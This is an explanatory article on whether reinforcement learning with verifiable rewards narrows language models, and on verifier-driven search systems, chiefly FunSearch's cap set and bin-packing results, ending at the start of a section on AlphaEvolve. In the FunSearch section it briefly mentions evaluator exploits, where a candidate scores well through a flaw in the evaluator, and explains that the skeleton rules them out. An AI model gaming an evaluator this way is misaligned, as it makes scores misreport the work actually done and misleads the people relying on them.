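# Search systems with automatic verifiers that found results beyond known answers

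## The claim that checkable rewards narrow models, and what a verifier is

A language model can propose far more programs, formulas and proofs than any person could read. Several research groups have therefore paired a model with a verifier to work on problems in mathematics and computer science. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate result. The best-known of these systems come from Google DeepMind: FunSearch, which looks for programs that build mathematical objects; AlphaEvolve, which rewrites whole algorithms; and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs. All three have produced new results.

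These results bear on a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which changes a model's weights to make outputs accepted by a verifier more likely. RLVR is the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that RLVR concentrates a model on solutions the model could already reach and makes it lose others. The new constructions and proofs look like counterexamples to this narrowing thesis, but whether they are depends on the thesis's exact claim and on what the verifier checks.

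### How the training works

RLVR starts from a base model, meaning a language model before reinforcement learning, and repeats a short loop. The training program picks a problem and samples a group of answers from the current model, often 8 or 16. A verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The program then updates the weights to make the answers that scored well more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions, because the model trains on its own successful attempts.

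The strength of the push on each answer is its advantage. Most of the studies below used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In GRPO the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose that one answer in a group of eight is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. A rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all eight answers fail, every score equals the mean, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, and implementations usually add a small constant to avoid the division by zero.) The problems that most need a new line of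 reasoning are thus the ones that give no reward signal, a difficulty that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes as its reason for ordering the training problems by a curriculum.

This gap comes from the group-relative formula, not from reinforcement learning in general. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave wrong answers a reward of −1. In their set-up, a group of eight failures still lowers the probability of those eight answers, which shifts probability towards others.

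### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt does not show how many problems a model can solve given several attempts, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If one attempt succeeds with chance p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

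The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might have a 0.05 chance of solving each of two problems, A and B. Training then raises the chance for A to 0.9 and lowers the chance for B to zero.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | about 99% |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model is nine times as good. From 14 attempts on, the base model is ahead.

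In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found two problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

### The evidence for narrowing

In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this pattern central to the debate. Its mathematics experiments compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME), and the number of samples per problem, k, went up to 1,024. The trained models led at small k on every benchmark,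 but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The curves for code and visual reasoning were similar.

They also followed one training run over time. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% in the base model to 26.1% at step 150 and 42.5% at step 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then 64.3%. On held-out problems of the same kind, pass@256 fell further, from 69.1% in the base model to 63.9%. In this run, the loss in pass@256 was small compared with the gain in pass@1, and it grew with training. Early in training the loss can be absent. At step 150, the trained model was a point ahead of the base model on another benchmark, MATH500, even at 256 attempts.

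The lists of solved problems show this more concretely. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved. On a stretch of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which were among the 23 that the base model solved.

Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that the base model already contained all of the trained model's lines of reasoning. The evidence for this is thinner, since it comes from two AIME problems, too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and found that the base model assigned the trained model's responses a high probability, similar to that of its own more typical output. Their explanation for the general pattern is more persuasive. They argue that the space of possible texts is so large that training can only find rewards near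 what the base model already tends to write, because text far from that is mostly nonsense that scores zero. They contrasted RLVR with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled model stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

An average score can hide turnover, since a model may gain ten problems and lose ten others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore sorted questions into four groups: solved by both the base and the trained model, only by the trained one, only by the base one, or by neither. A question counted as solved if the model gave at least one correct answer within a fixed number of samples, up to 8,192 for mathematics and 16,384 for some puzzles. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model still solved 2,388 questions, gained 48 and lost 175, while 793 were solved by neither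 version. Losses outnumbered gains for every model they tested, though at 14 billion parameters the numbers were small (8 gained and 23 lost in one case, 16 and 23 in the other).

A language model gives every permitted text some positive probability, so no solution ever becomes impossible. Under their method, a question counts as "lost" when the model's chance of solving it has fallen so low that thousands of samples contain no correct answer. Likewise, a "new" solution is one the base model could always have produced, but so rarely, perhaps one time in a billion, that sampling would not find it in practice.

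### Lucky answers and longer training

One objection to this measure is that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and with a thousand attempts at a problem whose answer is a short integer, some successes may be luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) is also correct. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every K up to 1,024.

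They also gave a reason to expect this. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does so by accident. If α exceeds β, as it surely does, the average GRPO advantage of a response with correct reasoning is (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ, where p_c is the share of responses with correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is positive, and the average advantage of a response with faulty reasoning is negative, so a verifier that checks only answers still rewards correct reasoning more than faulty reasoning on average.

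The argument is correct for groups in which some answers succeed and some fail, but it doesn't cover problems that the model never solves. Luck also doesn't explain all of the earlier finding. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is next to impossible. They had also read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it got right, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 questions. CoT-Pass@K probably shrinks the base model's lead at large k, and in some cases removes it, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost.

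Another reply holds that the early experiments stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper, which presents a recipe for prolonged training, attributes the negative results to training in a single domain for too few steps. ProRL extends GRPO with several ways to keep the model exploring, including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model and a periodic reset of that copy, so that the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point permanently. On a few puzzle types from the Reasoning Gym collection, ProRL seems to reach further than the base model. Wu and colleagues found that it kept its lead up to the largest number of samples they tried. On other puzzles it did not keep its lead. In one about counting legs, ProRL was right on 28% of questions with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached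 40% and ProRL 30%. The count of 48 gained and 175 lost above is also for a ProRL model, so ProRL provides evidence for both sides.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to reconcile the two camps. They simplified the problem to a model that picks a single token (a word or word fragment) and asked how training changes the token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes a probability. For a token v the expected change is

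η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

where η is the step size, π the current probability, A the advantage, and the sum runs over all other tokens u. The factor π(v) stands in front of everything, so a token that the model almost never samples hardly moves, however good it is. Early in training, probability flows to tokens that are both good and already common. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage and connect it with shrinkage. As the favourite approaches probability 1, the term 1 − π(v) goes to zero and its growth stops. If the model now happens to sample a rarer and better token, that token's advantage draws probability away from the old favourite. This is the exploration stage, in which the model's reach can expand.

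This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on the model sampling the better token at all. The order of the stages also fits poorly with two sets of training runs that other researchers tracked, in which the expansion came first. Wu and colleagues found that coverage on two benchmarks rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below where it began. Chen and colleagues found that some previously unsolvable problems became solvable early in training, while a larger number of solvable ones became unsolvable.

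Chen and colleagues explain that order by arguing that if one answer in a group of eight is right, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. On this reading, much of the narrowing comes from the choice of problems and the length of training.

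### Results from 2026

Most of these experiments used small models, because drawing thousands of samples per problem takes a lot of compute. In the largest test so far, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The paper describes a "discovery" phase that expands the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a long "sharpening" phase within the new range, so expansion again comes first. It explains discovery as the unlocking of dormant pathways, which a defender of the narrowing thesis could accept fairly easily.

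Yang tested whether the crossovers were statistically significant. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars cannot show that two curves cross. Yang re-tested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves visibly crossed those of their base models, between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The limit on answer length mattered a great deal, because base models produce rambling answers and a tight limit cuts them off more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 competition problems, screened for overlap with one of the training sets, two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL, fell behind their base model. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

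This weakens the original evidence but doesn't overturn it. In Yang's simulations, the test often misses small losses, so a crossing it doesn't support may still be real. In Yang's controlled runs, all four variants of GRPO trained from a single base model fell behind that model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. In the crossovers that held up, the trained models had come to repeat a single wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. The cause was not a general decline on hard problems, where performance improved on average.

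Results differ when models are trained to act over many turns, for example by calling tools and reading their output. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding, database queries, tool use and a grid game. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same for one category of tool-use tasks, with a lead of 4 percentage points at 64 attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models' individual actions were no better than before, and on average slightly worse, but that the models were better at recovering from errors and completing long sequences of actions. A base model may have a good chance of getting each step right and still almost never complete the whole sequence. If each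 of twenty independent steps has a one-half chance of success, all twenty succeed about once in a million tries. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained models' advantage shrank or disappeared.

### Two claims under one name

People use the narrowing thesis to mean two claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that common RLVR training reduces the range of solutions a model reaches. The stronger claim is that optimising against an automatic check cannot produce results beyond what is already known.

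The evidence for the weak form of the claim is fairly good. Several groups have found losses with different models and algorithms, usually of a few percentage points at large k. This is only a tendency, and it varies with model size, the choice of training problems, the length of training and the number of turns the model has to act.

The strong form does not follow from the weak one, and none of the experiments above tests it. They compare a trained model with its own base model on questions whose answers were already known. Whether a solution is within the base model's reach is a separate question from whether it is already known. A solution that the base model would produce once in a million attempts is, loosely speaking, within its reach but may still be new to mathematicians, while one far outside its reach may already be in a textbook. The strong form also covers systems that do no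 training. FunSearch, for example, searches with a frozen model (one whose weights do not change), so the model cannot lose range through training.

### What the verifier checks

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correctness, the share of tests passed, constraint satisfaction, and proof validity among the signals used for reasoning models. For the strong form of the claim, the important distinction is whether a verifier already contains the answer.

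An answer-matching verifier compares an output with a stored correct answer. In one AIME 2024 problem, the task is to find how many residents of a town own all four of a set of objects, given the numbers who own various ones. The verifier extracts the final number from the model's response and returns 1 if it is 73, the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the standard definition of the reward.

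A property-checking verifier tests whether an output has a required property, without comparing it to a stored answer. In the Countdown puzzle, the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, using each exactly once. The verifier evaluates the expression and checks which numbers it uses, so it accepts both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). The person who writes the verifier doesn't need to know either solution, or even whether one exists.

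An answer-matching verifier cannot reward a result that nobody has found, because someone must supply the answer before training begins. If the stored answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the correct one. A model might reach a stored answer by an original method and be rewarded, but a worthless method that produced the same answer would be rewarded too. Nearly all the training problems in the mathematics experiments above are of this type, so they were a poor source of new results from the start. Tests for computer code are an intermediate case, because the expected outputs are stored but the program is not, and an algorithm faster than any in the literature would pass.

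A property check, which accepts any valid solution, does not by itself prevent narrowing in the weak sense. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, chose Countdown because a computer can list every valid solution, which let them measure the share a model still finds. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the success rate per attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Most of the loss occurred at the first arithmetic step. When Zhou and Li supplied a neglected opening, such as "4 ×", completions of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, so the model could still complete solutions that it now rarely started on its own.

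For proofs, the usual property-checking verifier is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language, such as a + b = b + a for all natural numbers, and then writes a proof, often with commands that fill in routine steps. Lean translates the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel accepts any proof whose steps follow from the rules, without comparing it to a reference proof, and rejects any proof with a gap, whether a person or a language model wrote it. It does not check whether the formal statement expresses the question the mathematician had in mind, so a person has to read the statement to make sure. Because AlphaProof trains by reinforcement learning against Lean, it is the DeepMind system closest to RLVR.

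Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects, so a group of failed proofs gives a group-relative update no signal to learn from, just as a group of wrong answers does. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead use evaluators, which are property-checking verifiers written as ordinary programs that usually return a score. For example, one task is to find a large set of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. The evaluator checks every triple and, if none is evenly spaced, returns the size of the set. It returns 4 for {1, 2, 4, 5} and 8 for {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14}. It would score a record-size set the same way, because it doesn't rely on a stored record. Long before the search reaches a record, the scores separate poor candidates from slightly better ones that the search can build on.

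## FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points in a grid with no three on a line, and the cap set problem is to find the largest one for each number of dimensions, n. It resembles the task of finding whole numbers with no three evenly spaced. The grid, which mathematicians call F_3^n, has three positions along each axis, so each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic wraps around at 3, so 2 + 1 equals 0. Three different points lie on a line when they add up to zero in every coordinate, which happens when the three digits in each coordinate are either all equal or all different.

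In two dimensions there are nine points and twelve lines. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size 4, the maximum in two dimensions. They contain no line because at least one coordinate on every line takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and none of these points contains a 2. Any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

The same idea gives a cap set of size 2^n in any dimension n, made of all the vectors without a 2, but larger ones exist. The maximum is 9 in three dimensions and 112 in six. Beyond six dimensions, nobody knows the exact value.

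A program can easily check a proposed cap set. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one third point, so the program goes through all the pairs and looks up whether the third point is in the set. For a set of 512 points, that takes about 131,000 look-ups. Finding a large cap set is much harder. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about seven million lines, and there are roughly 3^1600 ways to pick 500 of the points. The previous record in eight dimensions was 496 points, which mathematicians had reached by combining cap sets from lower dimensions.

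### How the search works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) presented FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". People write a program that builds a cap set, and a language model repeatedly rewrites one function in that program rather than producing a cap set directly.

The fixed part of the program is the skeleton. For cap sets it is a greedy algorithm, meaning one that takes the best-looking option at each step and never undoes a choice. It gives every vector a numerical priority, then goes through the vectors from highest to lowest, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a line with two vectors already there. The open part is the function that computes the priority.

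At the start, this function returns 0 for every vector, so the skeleton breaks ties by dictionary order and picks exactly the vectors without a 2. This gives 256 points in eight dimensions. Any improvement on 256 requires a better ordering.

The skeleton never adds a vector that completes a line, so its output is a cap set whatever the priority function does. The model therefore cannot submit an invalid set, which rules out the simplest kind of evaluator exploit (a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator). A poor priority function leads to a small set, and a function that crashes or exceeds the time limit gets no score.

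The search then repeats a loop:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions and puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds the opening line of a version 2 with no body.
2. The model writes the body. The researchers used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and kept it frozen throughout.
3. The evaluator runs the whole program, checks the set and returns its size.
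4. If the program worked, FunSearch stores it with its score, and it can appear in later prompts.

FunSearch uses evolutionary search, which easily gets stuck when one fairly good program and its close variants fill the population. It therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it deletes the programs in the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each island with a top program from a surviving one.

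Within an island, FunSearch groups the programs by score and chooses a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. A lower temperature T favours high scores more strongly. T starts at 0.1, falls steadily and jumps back up after every 30,000 programs, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on the best programs. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

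The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. A typical run used 15 copies of the model to write programs and about 150 processors to evaluate them.

### Why search for programs

A list of 512 vectors is hard to improve by small edits, because changing one vector usually either puts three vectors on a line or leaves the size of the set unchanged. A small edit to a priority function can change hundreds of vectors at once while keeping any regularity the function already has. This advantage grows with the size of the set. The largest set FunSearch built for this problem has 237,984 vectors, and the function that generates it is about twenty lines of code.

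Alhussein Fawzi, one of the lead researchers, told Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, that the team had first used reinforcement learning to search directly for constructions, but that this had not scaled to large problems. They had not tried reinforcement learning on programs. Davis (2024) quotes Fawzi's answer in a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*.

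Romera-Paredes and colleagues link FunSearch's success to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. They suggest that good solutions to structured problems have short descriptions, and that the search favours short descriptions. Davis objects that a program that tries every possible set is also short, and would find the true maximum given enough time. He is right that shortness alone explains little, but the evaluator's time limit (30 seconds for cap sets) excludes such programs, so the search favours programs that are both short and fast.

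### A larger cap set in eight dimensions

FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in dimensions three to seven. In dimension eight, where the previous best was 496, it found a cap set of size 512, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In dimension nine it found a cap set of size 1,082, which equals a bound that already followed from earlier work.

FunSearch's 512-point cap set is a counterexample to the strong form of the narrowing thesis, which holds that optimising against an automatic check cannot go beyond what is known. The evaluator had no answer to compare with, and the model could not have memorised a set that nobody had found. The result does not test the weak form, because the model's weights were not updated during the search.

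According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers also noticed a pattern in the order in which the program built the cap set. The first 128 vectors contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero digits, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no natural order, so the pattern was visible only because the skeleton added vectors by priority.

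The code helped explain which vectors were in each group. With the coordinates numbered 0 to 7, a vector's priority depended on whether the coordinates in each of three pairs were equal: 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. The researchers called each match a reflection. Of the 256 vectors without a zero, the set contains exactly the 128 with at least two reflections. The researchers worked out similar rules for the rest and wrote a short explicit recipe for all 512 points. This recipe closely resembled the construction of the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in six dimensions, which Raymond Hill published in 1973.

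### The growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension than about its value in any one dimension. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c_n points, the growth rate is the limit of c_n^(1/n) as n increases. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that this rate is at most 2.756. It is at least 2 because the vectors without a 2 form a cap set of 2^n points.

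Combining a cap set with itself can raise the lower bound on the growth rate. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set, where the dimensions add and the sizes multiply. The Hill cap therefore gives a growth rate of at least 112^(1/6), about 2.196. FunSearch's record set in eight dimensions gives only 512^(1/8), about 2.181, so it did not improve this bound.

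Yves Edel developed a better method that uses admissible sets, which are sets of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. All vectors in an admissible set have the same length, n, and the same number of nonzero digits, w, but no two have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions. For any three vectors, some coordinate must contain the digits 0, 1 and 2, or two zeros and one nonzero digit. For example, (1,2,0), (1,0,2) and (0,1,2) form an admissible set with n = 3 and w = 2, because their second digits are 2, 0 and 1. An admissible set has at most C(n, w) vectors, one for each choice of positions. A full-size set, written I(n, w), reaches this maximum.

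A single finite admissible set is enough to prove a bound for all large dimensions. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the general part of the argument already existed, so improving the bound only required finding a better finite object. An evaluator could score each candidate.

Edel's 2004 bound was 2.2173, and Fred Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 in 2022 with an I(11, 7). FunSearch found an I(12, 7), which gives 2.2184. To make the code easier to read, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score, which subtracted a tiny amount for each high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. The new function always handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. When the researchers checked the set itself, they found that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged.

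All three runs that found a full I(12, 7) produced a set with this symmetry, although fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have it. The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton to look only for those. In 24 dimensions, this cut the number of possible vectors from about 280 billion (3^24) to 5.8 million (7^8), because seven codes are enough to describe each group of three digits. FunSearch then found a full I(15, 10), which gives 2.2194, and an incomplete set in 24 dimensions, which gives 2.2202.

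The increase in the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 was the largest in 20 years, but it is small compared with the remaining gap to the upper bound of 2.756. Relative to the old bound, it doubles the guaranteed size of a cap set about once every 700 dimensions. Most of the increase came after people had read a program, found a pattern and narrowed the search, so it was not the result of the automatic loop alone.

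### Packing bins

FunSearch was also tested on online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins of equal size as possible. The usual rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin where it still fits. The model started from best fit and rewrote a function that scores each bin for the arriving item.

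The researchers measured how far each rule exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins needed. On the small problems in a standard test collection, best fit used 5.81% more bins than the bound and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. On the largest problems in the collection, best fit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's rule 2.47% more. With 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems, best fit used 3.79% more and a second FunSearch rule 0.03% more. FunSearch had developed the first rule on problems the size of the small ones and the second on problems with 5,000 items. Both rules also worked on problems larger than those used in the search.

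Several of the rules put an item into the fullest bin only if it fits very tightly. Otherwise, they put it in a bin where it leaves more space, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill.

A program can check the size of a cap set with certainty, but a packing rule's score is an average over sample problems and may not carry over to items of other sizes. FunSearch's packing rules also had fairly easy baselines to beat. In their main comparison, Romera-Paredes and colleagues include only first fit and best fit, although they cite earlier automatically generated rules that beat best fit.

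### Which parts of the system mattered

To see what each component contributed, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time and searched for the symmetric I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors. They ran each version five times, for up to about 2.5 million programs.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
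| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (every prompt is the first one) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the model writes code for the whole ordering) | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The skeleton and evolution affected the average set size most. StarCoder never completed the set, but it found sets large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound. Each setup had five runs, so the difference between two successes and one means little.

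The version without evolution samples one model repeatedly from one prompt, so it resembles a pass@k test with k in the millions. It never found the full set, but the same model with the same weights did when the prompt included its earlier programs. A search that builds on partial successes can therefore find solutions that are out of practical reach for repeated sampling.

The researchers used random edits to test whether the system needed a language model. They wrote rules for inserting, deleting and changing operations in the code, and had to keep adding special cases by hand. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. But the random edits did better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop account for much of the system's performance.

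FunSearch found larger sets than CP-SAT, a conventional solver that looks for values satisfying a list of logical constraints. The team ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra help, the solver found an I(9, 5) but none of the larger sets in the comparison, while FunSearch reached I(12, 7). The solver reached I(11, 7) with constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, and FunSearch reached I(15, 10) with the symmetry from its own earlier program.

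According to the supplement's estimate, repeating the I(15, 10) search with StarCoder would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 in rented computing.

### Davis's objections

Davis accepted that the results were new but thought the excitement about them unwarranted. He mainly argued that the language model does very little mathematics. The model receives two functions, without the skeleton, the evaluator or any definition of the problem, and writes a third like them. A system with superhuman mathematical ability in its place would have no chance to use that ability. Davis concluded that FunSearch's success is no evidence of how much mathematics the model knows.

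He slightly overstates how little information the model is given. The published template describes the open function as giving the priority for adding a vector "to the cap set", so the prompt probably included the problem's name. He is right on the larger point, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree. They describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs with occasional interesting ideas, and believe it uses little context about the problem.

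The model still saves a great deal of time by proposing sensible changes to programs. In the best I(15, 10) run, according to figures the team gave Davis, the first function was 1,161 vectors short of the full set. The gap was 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100 calls. Random edits needed more than a million programs to reduce the gap to 800.

Davis's second objection is about how much of the work people did. They chose the problem, wrote the skeleton and the evaluator, and noticed the symmetry. Davis gives 99.99% of the credit for noticing the symmetry to Ellenberg, a cap set expert who worked on the project. He also disputes the claim that FunSearch writes the hardest part of the program. He thinks inventing a good skeleton is harder than inventing a priority function, and that this is why the model wasn't allowed to change the skeleton.

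The experiment without a skeleton supports Davis, as does Omar Fawzi (2026), one of the system's creators, who calls the choice of a good skeleton crucial in his lecture slides, *FunSearch*. But the cap set skeleton is about as simple as a greedy algorithm can be, and it contains no hint of how to beat 496. On its own it produces 256 points, and the search doubled that. Davis suggested that a more sophisticated skeleton might work better, such as one whose priorities depend on the vectors chosen so far. According to the supplement, the team had tried such functions and done no better. People contributed much more to the growth rate result, where they redesigned the search halfway through.

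The publicity is easier to criticise. *MIT Technology Review* reported that DeepMind had cracked a famous unsolved problem, but the cap set problem remains unsolved, and the paper itself acknowledges that the new lower bound is far from the upper one. In the company's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) promised work on "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges" and repeated that the mathematician Terence Tao once called the cap set problem his favourite open question. Davis notes that the main question Tao had in mind was about the upper bound, and that Ellenberg and Gijswijt had settled it in 2017.

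Davis also asked which other problems the team had tried, since the paper reports only four. Two of those four were a graph problem and a relative of the cap set problem, and FunSearch improved bounds in both. The team published how often runs succeeded on some of the reported problems, but not how many problems it abandoned, so his question about cherry-picking remains unanswered.

He thought FunSearch was one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, but that forecast has held up less well. In June 2026, Omar Fawzi described the approach as very widely used and credited AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, with progress on hundreds of mathematical problems. Fawzi has an interest in the method's reputation, but the next two cases at least partly support his account.

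### Later records

FunSearch's bound on the growth rate was surpassed in less than a year. *Past and future of the cap set problem*, a survey from August 2024, lists a bound of 2.2208 by Eric Naslund. *X-evolve* (2025) describes another system that evolves programs with a language model. The system matched FunSearch's admissible sets and then found one with 1,270,863 vectors in 27 dimensions, which gives a bound of 2.2203. The paper presents this bound as new, although Naslund's was higher.

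Tyrrell conjectured that full-size admissible sets exist for all values of n and w. *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (2024) disproves this and shows that, apart from a few simple families, only finitely many full-size sets exist. This limits the method, though incomplete sets like FunSearch's best one remain possible in higher dimensions.

The highest bound so far, 2.2292, comes from a different approach. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) allows the small building blocks to contain lines and combines them so that the final set has none. The increase from 2.22175, the bound in Naslund's later work, is more than three times as large as FunSearch's, but the proof is a preprint from November 2026 and other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

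| Lower bound on the growth rate | Source |
|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, 2023 |
| 2.2208, later 2.22175 | Naslund |
| 2.2292 | Lu, 2026 (preprint) |

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions still has 512 points, according to Holden (2026), *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, a preprint also from November 2026. Holden also shows how to build FunSearch's set from a smaller cap set. The construction starts with a cap set that stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign, which here means swapping 1 and 2. A short rule replaces those two coordinates with four and copies slices of the old set into new positions. If the old set has s points, of which c have zeros in both coordinates, the new one has 4(s + c) points and two more dimensions. The Hill cap has s = 112 and c = 16, so the new set has 512 points,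 and it is the same as FunSearch's set up to a change of coordinates.

Applying the same rule to the known 236-point set in seven dimensions, where c = 40, gives 1,104 points in nine dimensions, above the previous record of 1,082. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of FunSearch's set. Holden, who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, coding and writing, also raised the record in eleven dimensions from 5,504 to 5,744 by another method. FunSearch's set is thus one short step from a construction published in 1973, but that step was explained only after a search had found the set.

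## AlphaEvolve and the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Like FunSearch, it combines frozen language models, an evaluator and an evolutionary search. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods numerically, whereas FunSearch evolved programs that build their results directly.

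### What changed from FunSearch

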